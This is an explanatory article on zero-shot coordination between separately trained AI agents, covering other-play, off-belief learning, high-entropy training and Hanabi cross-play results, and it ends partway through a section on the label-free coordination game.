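# Zero-shot coordination between AI agents and its assumption of a commonly known environment

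## What zero-shot coordination asks of separately trained agents

Zero-shot coordination is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Agents that different parties have trained separately must work together the first time they meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, with self-driving cars from competing firms in mind. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, add the newer case of coding tools in which language models from different providers work on the same program.

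Suppose two delivery robots from different makers meet head-on in a narrow corridor, and each can swerve to its own left or right. They pass if both swerve left or both swerve right, and collide otherwise. Each robot follows a policy, a rule that gives its action, or the odds of each action, based on everything it has seen and done so far. Makers usually produce this policy by self-play, training the robot with a copy of itself until the pair does well. In the corridor, self-play ends with both copies keeping right or both keeping left, and which one is a matter of chance.

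Keeping right is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if both agents use the same one. Drivers follow this convention too, and Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out in *ConventionPlay* that it lets them avoid collisions without knowing where anyone else is going. The robots have no such established convention. Each maker's pair passes smoothly in the maker's own tests, and problems appear only in cross-play, which tests agents from separate training runs together. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use nearly the same example in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, and their robots crash half the time.

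Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. These are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Treutlein and colleagues note that all optimal policies in such games are interchangeable, at least against an optimal opponent. In a cooperative game, how well the agents do together can depend heavily on which optimal policy each one learns in training.

### The corridor as a formal task

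The standard description of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents share one reward, and each sees only part of the state. Treutlein and colleagues define it by nine components, which look like this in the corridor:

| Component | In the corridor |
|---|---|
| Set of agents | The robot that enters from the north end (agent 1) and the robot that enters from the south end (agent 2) |
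| States | The positions of both robots and the destination of each |
| Joint actions | One choice per robot from "left", "right" and "wait" |
| Transition probabilities | The odds of each next state, given the present state and the joint action; a wheel may slip |
| Reward function | One number for the pair, given the state and the joint action |
| Joint observations | What each robot's sensors can report: its own destination and the other robot's position |
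| Observation probabilities | The odds of each sensor report, given the true state and the last joint action |
| Initial state distribution | The odds of each starting arrangement |
| Horizon | The number of steps before the episode ends |

At every step, each robot receives its own observation of the environment's state and picks an action using only its own history of observations and actions. The pair then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The south robot never learns where the north robot is heading, and neither robot can see the other's policy.

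A pass is worth +1 and a collision −1. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same values for matching and mismatching moves in a game of left and right. The pair earns +0.5 if one robot waits while the other swerves, because they get through late, and 0 if both wait, because nobody moves. Each robot makes a single decision, to keep the arithmetic short.

A joint policy π contains one policy for each agent, π₁ and π₂. Its expected return is

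J(π₁, π₂) = the expected sum of the rewards when agent 1 follows π₁ and agent 2 follows π₂.

Some papers discount later rewards, which changes nothing here. Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest J. In the corridor, two joint policies, "both right" and "both left", reach the maximum of 1, so the objective does not favor either.

### Scoring a meeting of strangers

Suppose designer A has trained the joint policy πᴬ and designer B the joint policy πᴮ. Their cross-play score is

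XP(πᴬ, πᴮ) = ½ [ J(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴮ) + J(π₁ᴮ, π₂ᴬ) ].

The first term sends A's robot in from the north and B's from the south, and the second swaps the ends. The average matters because a joint policy may treat the two positions differently. Let A's robots both keep right and B's both keep left. Designer C is more cautious: C's north robot always waits and C's south robot always keeps right. The pairings then earn:

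| | South robot from A | South robot from B | South robot from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North robot from A** | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **North robot from B** | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **North robot from C** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores. A and B have a cross-play score of −1, the worst possible, although each scores a perfect 1 in self-play. A and C score (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which is more than C's robots score with each other. B and C score (−1 + 0.5)/2 = −0.25.

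Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, summarise such a matrix with average self-play, the mean of the diagonal entries, and average cross-play, the mean of the rest. Here those are about 0.83 and −0.17. A large gap between them is the usual sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues' matrix for the card game Hanabi shows a similarly wide gap. Agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 with separately trained agents that had used the same training method.

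The score generalises directly to more than two agents. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines it as the average return over all ways of assigning one agent from each of n training runs to the n positions, which reduces to the formula above when n = 2.

In practice, tests seldom involve separate designers. Most researchers write one program, run it several times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random events) and pair the resulting agents. Wolski and colleagues describe this as a stand-in for the ideal test, in which independent parties would each write their own implementation, because few groups have the resources for that. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) adds a harder test called held-out cross-play, where the partners were trained by different methods.

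### What the designers may agree on

The makers could solve this by meeting and agreeing to keep right, but they cannot do the same for every situation their robots will face. Hu and colleagues therefore consider an agreement on how the agents learn instead. In their setup, several designers build agents that must interact in Dec-POMDPs nobody can name in advance, and the designers cannot coordinate once the task is known. Hu and colleagues ask, "what learning rule should these designers agree on?"

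A learning rule is a general training method, formally a function that takes in a Dec-POMDP and returns a joint policy, or a probability distribution over joint policies if training involves chance. The best rule is the one with the highest expected cross-play score when every designer applies it independently to the same task. Plain self-play is a poor candidate because in the corridor it yields "both right" or "both left" with equal probability, so two separate runs match half the time and the expected cross-play score is ½ · 1 + ½ · (−1) = 0. Hu and colleagues propose other-play, which trains an agent with partners whose policies are randomly relabeled by the task's symmetries.

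The designers settle on the rule before they learn the task, which keeps the problem from becoming trivial. Each then trains a joint policy alone, keeps one of its agents and discards the rest. The remaining agents play one episode together. The rule has to be general, because a rule such as "in corridors, keep right" would itself be a convention. For the same reason, Muglich and colleagues exclude any method with ingredients tailored to one policy in one particular task.

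Designers may therefore share the learning rule, which tells each of them how the other will train, and the exact environment, with the same states, dynamics, observations and rewards. They may not share policies, train their agents together or study recordings of each other's agents. Muglich and colleagues add that designers cannot agree on random seeds.

The designers also cannot rely on shared labels. Hu and colleagues allow them to have the same environment without common names for its states, actions and observations. Action 0 may be a swerve to the left in A's software and a swerve to the right in B's, so the rule "always prefer action 0" would not help the robots coordinate. "Exact" thus means exact up to a renaming. Treutlein and colleagues would also forbid shared code and parameters. The dispute is about how much of a method can count as a general idea.

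### Common knowledge

The standard formulation makes the environment common knowledge, a term from philosophy and game theory. This is a slightly stronger condition than both designers having the exact environment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) opens with the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Every student may know this while believing that nobody else does, in which case it is only mutual knowledge. Once one student says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge, because every student knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E(p) means "everyone knows p", mutual knowledge of p is E(p) alone, while common knowledge of p is E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))) and every further step.

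The corridor shows why the further steps matter. Suppose a sign reads "keep right", and a robot that has not seen it picks a side at random. Both robots have seen the sign, but each believes the other has not. Each therefore expects to earn 0 by swerving, since the other is equally likely to go left or right, and 0.5 by waiting. Both wait, and the pair earns 0 when it could have earned 1, even though both had read the sign.

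If each robot is then told in private that the other has seen the sign too, both know the rule and know that the other knows it. Yet each still believes that the other knows only the rule, as in the earlier case, and will therefore wait. The best response to a waiting robot is to swerve to either side, so both swerve with no reason to prefer the right, and they may collide. If a loudspeaker had read the sign out in the corridor, there would have been no step at which either robot could be wrong about what the other knew.

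The philosopher David Lewis also based his account of convention on common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people follow a convention in his sense when they settle on one of several stable solutions because they have common knowledge of the game, their rationality, and their intention to follow that solution and no other. Zero-shot coordination keeps common knowledge of the game and uses an agreed learning rule roughly in place of common knowledge of rationality. It drops common knowledge of intentions, since no designer knows which solution the other's training run has found.

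Hu and colleagues assume that the game is "commonly known among both agents". Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) explain in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* that, for reinforcement learning, this means all the separately trained agents must have had identical, exact copies of the simulator. In practice, the designers would have to agree on the simulator's implementation details beforehand or share the code.

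An agent trained this way need not hold any explicit belief about what its partner knows, because the training set-up builds in the endless sequence. Designer A trains both robots in A's simulator, so A's robot practises with a partner that learned from the same copy, alongside a robot that also learned from it, and so on. If B's copy is identical, what A's robot has learned about its partner's situation is also true of B's robot. But if the copies differ, for example in the penalty for a collision, A's robot has learned to work with a partner trained under different conditions from B's robot.

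The usual test, cross-play between agents trained from different random seeds of one program, cannot reveal what happens when the assumption of a commonly known environment fails. The agents all train in the same simulator, so the assumption holds automatically. This does no harm for a card game with printed rules, and Anwar and colleagues accept the assumption there, but they doubt that it holds in most settings outside games.

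### The neighbouring problem of ad hoc teamwork

An older line of research also deals with unfamiliar partners. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that collaborates well with teammates it has never met. They open with the example of a cyclist who falls in a foreign park. Strangers run to help, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, or which language the others speak.

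The test they propose judges one agent at a time. The tester draws a team from a pool of possible teammates, checks that it can do the task to a minimum standard, and replaces one member at random with the candidate. The tester then does the same with a second candidate, using the same teams. The candidate with the higher total score over many draws is the better ad hoc teammate. Candidates have to work with the teammates as they are. Some teammates may be old software that nobody can alter any more, and some may not know that they belong to a team.

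Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, reduce the problem to three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over the teammates, and a common objective. According to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), the most common method today is to train the agent against a large and varied population of partners. The training searches for the best response to that population, which is the policy with the highest average return across it.

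In zero-shot coordination, the partner's designer also built it to work with unfamiliar agents and used the same learning rule, so the partner is not arbitrary. Hu and colleagues note another difference from ad hoc teamwork, which is that ad hoc agents typically learn about their teammates during the interaction, whereas a zero-shot agent's policy is fixed in training, though it may still react to what the partner does.

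The two problems can have different answers in the same corridor. If half of a population of self-play robots keep right and half keep left, a robot that meets one of them earns 0 on average by swerving and 0.5 by waiting, so the ideal ad hoc robot waits. But if two makers both follow this reasoning, their robots stand facing each other and earn 0. They would do better with a rule designed for both robots to follow. If nothing distinguishes the two ends of the corridor, each robot can wait with probability w and otherwise pick a side at random. They earn 0.5 when exactly one waits, which happens with probability 2w(1 − w), and 0 on average otherwise. The expected reward is therefore w(1 − w), so the robots can earn up to 0.25 on average, at w = ½, without any convention.

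Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. This description omits the agreed learning rule, which accounts for the difference between the two answers in the corridor example.

The term "zero-shot coordination" is now used more loosely. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that the original formulation required partners trained with the same algorithm, and that later work allowed partners trained with other methods and even people, which brings it close to ad hoc teamwork. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) defines the goal as cooperation with unknown agents trained by different methods. There is an argument for the broader definition when people are involved. Sriraman and colleagues object that humans do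 not reliably converge on the solution a convention-avoiding method would pick, because personal context and earlier dealings shape what they do. This objection is weaker for robots from two different companies, which have no earlier dealings to draw on.

The older problem of ad hoc teamwork began with a weaker assumption about the environment than zero-shot coordination makes. Stone and colleagues let the agent under test know the domain and the pool its teammates will come from, but they warn that teammates may not all have the same model of the world, or know what the others can sense and do.

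## Ten levers and the card game Hanabi

When designers do share the exact environment, its structure can partly replace an agreement. Hu and colleagues show this with a game in which two strangers simultaneously pull one of ten levers each, without talking. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but the pair earns the money only if both pull the same lever. The levers are not numbered, so nothing distinguishes the nine that pay 1 from one another.

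Self-play settles by chance on one of the nine levers with the full reward of 1, just as it settles on a side in the corridor. Two agents from separate runs therefore match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. Each would have earned 0.9 if both had chosen the tenth lever, but self-play never settles on it, because a pair that trains together can always earn 0.1 more by agreeing on one of the other nine.

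Other-play scrambles the nine full-pay levers between the two agents during training. Let agent 1 pull the 0.9 lever with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. However agent 2 divides the rest of its probability among the other nine, after the scrambling agent 1 hits the same one only one time in nine. The expected reward is

0.9pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/9.

The expected reward is highest at p = q = 1, where the pair earns 0.9. If both avoid the tenth lever, they earn 1/9 on average. In Hu and colleagues' test with 30 random seeds, the other-play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and earned the same with partners they had not trained with as they did in training.

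Some other sensible-looking rules, such as k-level reasoning, miss this solution. In k-level reasoning, each agent plays the best response to the agent one level below, starting from a partner that pulls levers at random. With that partner, a full-pay lever earns 0.1 on average and the tenth lever 0.09, so the first agent picks a full-pay lever, and so does the agent that best-responds to it. Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi, found low cross-play scores, and concluded that they should have expected this from the lever game. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, later got competitive scores by training all the levels at once, though this method would still pick a full-pay lever in the lever game.

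### Symmetries and the other-play objective

A symmetry is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the task unchanged. Formally, it is a map φ that pairs each state with exactly one state, each action with one action and each observation with one observation, such that

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s),

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i)

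for all states s and s′, joint actions a, observations o and agents i. P gives the transition probabilities, R the reward and O the observation probabilities. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, also require every starting state to keep its probability.

Φ is the set of all symmetries of a task. In the lever game, it contains all 9! = 362,880 reorderings of the nine full-pay levers, each of which leaves the tenth lever in place. In the one-decision corridor, one symmetry swaps left and right for both robots. Swapping them for only one robot is not a symmetry, because it would turn a pass into a collision.

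A symmetry φ also relabels policies. If τ is an agent's history of observations and actions, the relabelled policy φ(π) takes action φ(a) after history φ(τ) with the same probability that π takes a after τ. For example, a symmetry that swaps two levers turns the policy of always pulling the first into the policy of always pulling the second.

The other-play objective for two agents is then

J_OP(π) = E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

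where E_φ is the average over all φ in Φ, each equally likely. The average replaces self-play's single partner with all the relabelled versions of that partner.

Hu and colleagues prove that this objective equals the return when both agents relabel their policies independently. In the joint policy π_Φ, each agent draws a symmetry at random before the game, relabels its own policy with it, and plays the result to the end. The proof that J_OP(π) = J(π_Φ) needs two facts.

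The first is that relabelling both agents with the same symmetry does not change their return, since the task looks identical afterwards. So for any φ₁,

J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) = J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ₂(π₂))).

Because this holds for every φ₁, it also holds on average over all of them:

J_OP(π) = E_φ₁,φ₂ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ₂(π₂))).

The other fact is that two symmetries in a row make a symmetry, and every symmetry can be undone. Hold φ₁ fixed and let φ₂ run through Φ. The combination "φ₂, then φ₁" also runs through Φ and hits each member exactly once. An average over the combination is therefore the same as an average over φ₂ alone, which gives

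J_OP(π) = E_φ₁,φ₂ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) = J(π_Φ).

In the lever game, if the joint policy is for both agents to pull one particular full-pay lever, its mixture π_Φ has each agent pull one of the nine full-pay levers at random, which earns 1/9 on average. If the joint policy is for both to pull the tenth lever, the mixture is that same policy and earns 0.9.

The result matters because designers without common labels have to play such mixtures. Nothing in the task favours π over φ(π), so a learning rule that can output one is equally likely to output the other. The best the designers can do is choose the policy whose mixture earns most, which other-play does. Hu and colleagues conclude that neither designer gains by switching from other-play if the other keeps using it, and that no other pair of rules with this property earns more. This holds when one mixture is best, but if several tie, two designers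 may still choose different ones.

### Training with scrambled labels

At the start of each episode, the training program draws one symmetry for each agent, independently and at random, so it doesn't have to average over all 362,880 relabellings. Each agent then sees the environment through its own relabelling, and the program translates the agent's actions back before carrying them out. The lever that agent 1 sees as the third may be the seventh on the wall in one episode and the second in the next, while agent 2 has its own relabelling in each episode.

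The rest of the algorithm does not change, so designers can add other-play to any self-play method. Agents cannot build a convention on the scrambled labels, because no label means the same thing to both agents for long. They can still build one on anything the symmetries leave unchanged, such as the lever with a reward of 0.9.

### The rules of Hanabi

Most research on zero-shot coordination has used Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own.

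On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight information tokens and points out all the cards of one colour, or of one rank, in another player's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that does not come next in its colour, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores a point for each card played correctly, up to 25, but under the published rules it scores 0 if it loses all its lives.

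Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need. Good teams make up for this by inferring what their partners intend. If a partner uses a hint token to name a single red card, that card is probably playable, because otherwise the partner had little reason to mention it. Such inferences are efficient but easy to get wrong with a stranger. When Bard and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, the new pairs scored only slightly above zero, even though most of the agents did well with their own partners.

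Swapping Hanabi's five colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives it 5! = 120 symmetries. The ranks add none, because players must play a 1 before a 2 of the same colour.

### The experiment of 2020

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder, then the best reinforcement learning method for Hanabi self-play. They also tested an auxiliary task, predicting whether each card in the agent's hand is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained 12 models for each of the four combinations (both additions, either one alone, or neither), using four network designs with three seeds each. Every pair of models within a combination then played 10,000 games together.

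| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Base method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| Base method with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| Base method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised cross-play scores sixfold while barely lowering self-play scores. The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores even more, apparently because it pushed agents to act on what they could confidently predict about their cards. But its inventors designed it for Hanabi, so it is a weaker candidate for a rule that designers could adopt before knowing the task.

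The base agents had learned arbitrary codes. One used a hint of a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took this as "play your second card". Other-play removes codes that depend on specific colours, but not all arbitrary codes. The other-play agent that scored worst with unfamiliar partners used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works when the colours are swapped. The agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, while larger networks led to a wider range of strategies and lower cross-play scores.

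Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Players kept their points even if they lost all three lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but scores were higher with the other-play agent in 15 of the 20 comparisons on the same deck, and tied in two.

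### Where the symmetries come from

In this experiment, Hu and colleagues gave the algorithm the 120 recolourings rather than having it find them. They note that finding symmetries is a separate optimisation problem. Cui and colleagues call this problem computationally hard, and Muglich and colleagues say that it can be infeasible in large tasks.

Other-play uses the exact environment at this step. Under the equations above, a relabelling counts as a symmetry only if it exactly preserves every transition probability, reward and observation probability. If one designer's copy of the lever game wrongly listed a full-reward lever at 0.95, that lever would be the unique best choice for an agent trained on that copy, and the agent would never match a partner trained on the true rewards.

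Muglich and colleagues have agents learn the symmetries instead of supplying a list of them. The agents look for transformations that turn one excellent policy into another with the same expected return, even if the two policies take different paths through the task. In Hanabi, each designer trains six self-play policies, searches for transformations that preserve their scores, keeps the best 11 and uses them in other-play. Cross-play scores averaged 21.64 with this method, 8.61 with all 120 recolourings and 4.02 with no symmetries. The 8.61 is far below the 22.07 reported in 2020, which shows how much other-play scores depend on the underlying algorithm.

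The learned version doesn't require a list or access to the environment's internal rules. But each designer still measures returns by playing in a simulator, and a transformation that preserves the score in one copy of the simulator may not preserve it in another.

### Off-belief learning

Other-play does not remove conventions that relabelling leaves unchanged, such as the "any colour means fifth card" code. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead changes how an agent interprets its partner's actions.

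Suppose a partner points at a card and says it is green. The player then knows the card is green no matter who gave the hint, which makes this grounded information. If the partner only names the colour of playable cards, the player can also infer that the card is playable. That inference depends on the partner's policy and may be false with a stranger.

Off-belief learning keeps the first kind of information and blocks the second. The designer chooses a fixed base policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and trains a new policy π₁ as follows.

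1. The agent takes its own history τⁱ and works out a belief, B(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ | τⁱ, π₀). This is the probability of each possible full history τ of the game, hidden cards included, if π₀ had chosen every action so far.
2. For each action a that it could take now, the agent averages over this belief the immediate reward plus the expected later reward if everyone follows π₁ from then on. Call the result Q(a | τⁱ).
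3. The new policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | τⁱ)/T), where T is a small number called the temperature. The lower T is, the more reliably the agent takes the best action.

The agent thus interprets past actions as if π₀ had chosen them and plans for a future in which everybody plays π₁. A random player's choice of action does not depend on what it privately knows, so the choice carries no hidden message and the agent learns only from the action's visible effects. No agent can gain by using a secret code, because its partner will treat the code as noise.

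Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light with no penalty, remove a barrier for a penalty of 5 so that Bob sees the pet too, or leave the game with a reward of 1. Bob can then guess the animal, for +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or leave with a reward of 0.5. Self-play agents use the light as a code for the animal. They score +10 with a partner who has the same code and −10 with one who has the opposite code.

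Under off-belief learning, Bob interprets the light as if Alice had acted at random, so he still considers cat and dog equally likely. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so he leaves and the pair gets 0.5. Alice would do better by leaving at once, which earns 1. If she removes the barrier, Bob can see the pet and will guess correctly, which earns the pair 10 for the guess minus 5 for removing the barrier, or 5 in total. All the off-belief agents learned to remove the barrier. At the first level of k-level reasoning, Alice cannot find this solution and leaves, because she expects Bob's future actions to be random too.

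Hu and colleagues prove that π₀ and T determine π₁ uniquely in any turn-based game of limited length. The proof works backwards from the last move, where the value of each action depends only on the rewards and on a belief that π₀ has already fixed, so π₁ has only one solution there. Each earlier move depends on the solution for later moves and on another belief fixed by π₀, so it also has only one solution. In self-play, the beliefs depend on the policy that the agents are still learning, so several different solutions can each be self-consistent.

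Designers can also repeat the procedure. Level 2 uses the level 1 policy as its base, so the agent assumes its partner has been sharing useful facts rather than acting at random. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. Conventions reappear, but those at each level follow from the level below. In theory, separate designers who use the same settings arrive at the same conventions.

The table gives the results for two-player Hanabi, with five training runs for each method. In the last column, the partner is a bot that learned to imitate people from records of online games.

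| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows that a team can score nearly 21 points without conventions. For more than 60% of the cards it played, the player knew both the colour and the rank. Level 1 scored slightly lower than other-play in cross-play but about five points higher with the imitation bot, so a better cross-play score does not guarantee better play with a different kind of partner.

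### Where the beliefs come from

Off-belief learning doesn't need symmetries, but it uses the exact environment to compute beliefs. The belief P(τ | τⁱ, π₀) depends on how the environment moves from state to state and on what each player can observe. In Hanabi, it also depends on which cards are in the deck. For example, a player who sees two of the three red 1s on the table uses the fact that only one remains to work out the odds that a hidden card is a red 1.

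The full game has too many histories for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues use games played by π₀ to train a network that predicts the player's own hand from the history. While training π₁, the program samples a hand from this network and sets up an imagined game with those cards. It applies the agent's action in that game, lets the partner reply with the current π₁, and uses the result to update the action's value. This requires a simulator that the designer can set to any state. If one designer's deck had two 1s of each colour instead of three, the same history would produce different beliefs, and each designer's policy would still be unique, but only for that designer's own deck.

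The uniqueness proof also requires players to take turns. A game with one simultaneous move has no past to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Designers can convert such a game by putting the moves in order and hiding the first move from the second player, although the order they choose can change the result. In the ten-lever game, the second player would assume that the first pulled a lever at random, and would prefer the nine levers with the full reward because their expected reward is 0.1, compared with 0.09 for the other lever. It would have no reason to favour any one of the nine, so it would pick among them at random, and the first player could do no better than to pick one of the nine too. At a low temperature, the pair would earn about 1/9 on average, compared with 0.9 for other-play.

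Muglich and colleagues describe another case, with three identical levers and two rounds. Players earn 1 each time they match, and after the first round both see what the other pulled. Other-play agents choose at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat the choice, and if they don't, both pull the lever that neither has pulled. They earn 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 on average. Off-belief agents treat the first pull as noise and keep choosing at random, which earns 2/3 on average. Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief learning discards both hidden conventions and any that partners form during play.

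### Hanabi scores since 2025

Forkel and colleagues achieved the current best Hanabi cross-play scores without computing symmetries or beliefs. They used independent PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which each agent updates its own policy, and raised one setting, the entropy coefficient α. This coefficient controls the size of a bonus for keeping an agent's action probabilities spread out. Designers normally keep it low so that training ends in a policy that strongly favors one action in each situation.

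A one-move game shows why a larger bonus helps. Two agents each pick one of three actions. They score 2 if both pick the first or both pick the second, and lose 2 if they pick one of each. If either picks the third, they score 1. Ordinary self-play settles on the first or second action, so separately trained agents average 0. With a weak bonus, the training objective has two peaks, one for each convention. These merge into one at some α between 1.0 and 1.2. At the single peak, the agent gives the first two actions equal probability and the third the highest. After training, the designer makes the agent always take its most probable action, the third, so the pair always scores 1.

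Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, training that follows the exact gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) ends at the same joint policy from any starting point, and this policy respects all the symmetries of the task. The proof covers policies that store a separate set of probabilities for each history. An earlier version extended the proof to the noisy gradient estimates used in real training, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now present the extension as a conjecture.

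In Hanabi, the prediction held up well with neural networks. The low setting below is α = 0.01, and the high setting is α = 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Low α, self-play | Low α, cross-play | High α, self-play | High α, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

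A second network design scored slightly higher, with 24.46 for two players and 23.59 for five. The best two-player score for off-belief learning is 24.30, achieved by both Forkel and colleagues' own six-level version and an earlier extension of the method. Some deals make 25 impossible, so two-player cross-play scores have little room to improve.

The method does not work everywhere. If removing the barrier in the pet game reduces the reward by 8, the best policy without a code earns 10 − 8 = 2. But under a bonus strong enough to prevent codes, Bob acts so randomly that he often guesses wrong even when he can see the pet, and Alice learns to leave for a reward of 1. Forkel and colleagues found the same problem in Yokai, a newer test environment, where agents became compatible only at settings so high that they could hardly learn to play.

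High-entropy training also depends on the exact environment through the training itself rather than through a separate step, because the policy that all runs reach is the solution for one particular set of rewards and dynamics. All the runs in the table used the same simulator.

Near-perfect cross-play among agents of one kind does not show how well they play with other partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built human-like partners by training networks on more than 100,000 two-player games from an online Hanabi site, then refining them with reinforcement learning. With these partners, off-belief learning at level 4 averaged 21.04 points, other-play 13.91 and plain self-play 10.16. Other-play's median was 19, well above its mean, so a minority of very bad games pulled the average down. DeepSeek-R1, a language model not specially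 trained for Hanabi, averaged 5.43. It averaged 9.91 when given a description of the conventions that the site's players use, though over 100 games rather than the 1,000 that the other agents played.

In 2026, Hayler and colleagues found that newer language models still had trouble with a much smaller version of Hanabi. Most of the models' failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often the player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card should be played, but the player who gave the hint had not meant that.

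## Sharing an idea but not labels or code

The near-perfect Hanabi scores of recent years come from agents trained with the same program in the same simulator. Two separate companies would have less in common, and under Hu and colleagues' definition they would not even share names for the task's states, actions and observations. Treutlein and colleagues formalized this condition as a game between designers and showed that removing shared names does not prevent arbitrary conventions.

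### The label-free coordination game

In the label-free coordination game, the players are the designers, and each chooses a learning rule as their move. The game starts from one task, the true environment, in which the agents will meet. With two designers, it runs as follows.

1. Each designer receives a copy of the task with randomly assigned names for the agents, states, actions and observations.
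2. Each designer applies a learning rule to this copy and obtains a joint policy.
3. Each joint policy goes back into the names of the true environment. If several translations fit equally well, chance picks one.
4. Agent 1 follows its part of the first designer's joint policy and agent 2 its part of the second designer's. They play one episode, and both designers receive the return.

If the designers use the learning rules σ₁ and σ₂, their payoff is

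U(σ₁, σ₂) = E J(f₁(π)₁, f₂(ρ)₂),

where π and ρ are the joint policies that the two rules produce, f₁ and f₂ are the translations, and E averages over the random names, the random translations and any chance in training. The aim is to find a single rule σ to recommend to everyone, the one with the highest U(σ, σ).

The names are always whole numbers starting from 1. Treutlein and colleagues interpret this to mean that the designers have agreed on a format for writing tasks down, but each writes down this particular task alone.

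Once its names are translated, each copy has the same transition, observation and starting-state probabilities as the true environment, and the same rewards. Mathematicians call such a translation an isomorphism, and a symmetry is an isomorphism between a task and itself. No copy differs in substance, as it would if it had a wrong reward or a missing action. The structure of the task therefore remains common knowledge, and the designers lack only a way to translate names between their copies.

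The agents lose their names too, which can be costly. Suppose two agents each choose X or Y. They earn 1 if they choose differently, −½ if both choose X and −1 if both choose Y. With names, the designers could send agent 1 to X and agent 2 to Y and earn 1 every time. Without names, and with nothing else to tell the agents apart, both agents have to follow the same policy. If it picks X with probability x, the pair earns

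2x(1 − x) − ½x² − (1 − x)²,

which peaks at x = 4/7 with a value of only 1/7. The best policy here has to randomise, whereas every Dec-POMDP has an optimal self-play policy that never does.

### Two levers and two rounds

Hu and colleagues argue that other-play is the best rule for designers who share no labels, but their argument assumes that only one solution scores highest. Treutlein and colleagues built a small game in which two solutions tie for the highest score.

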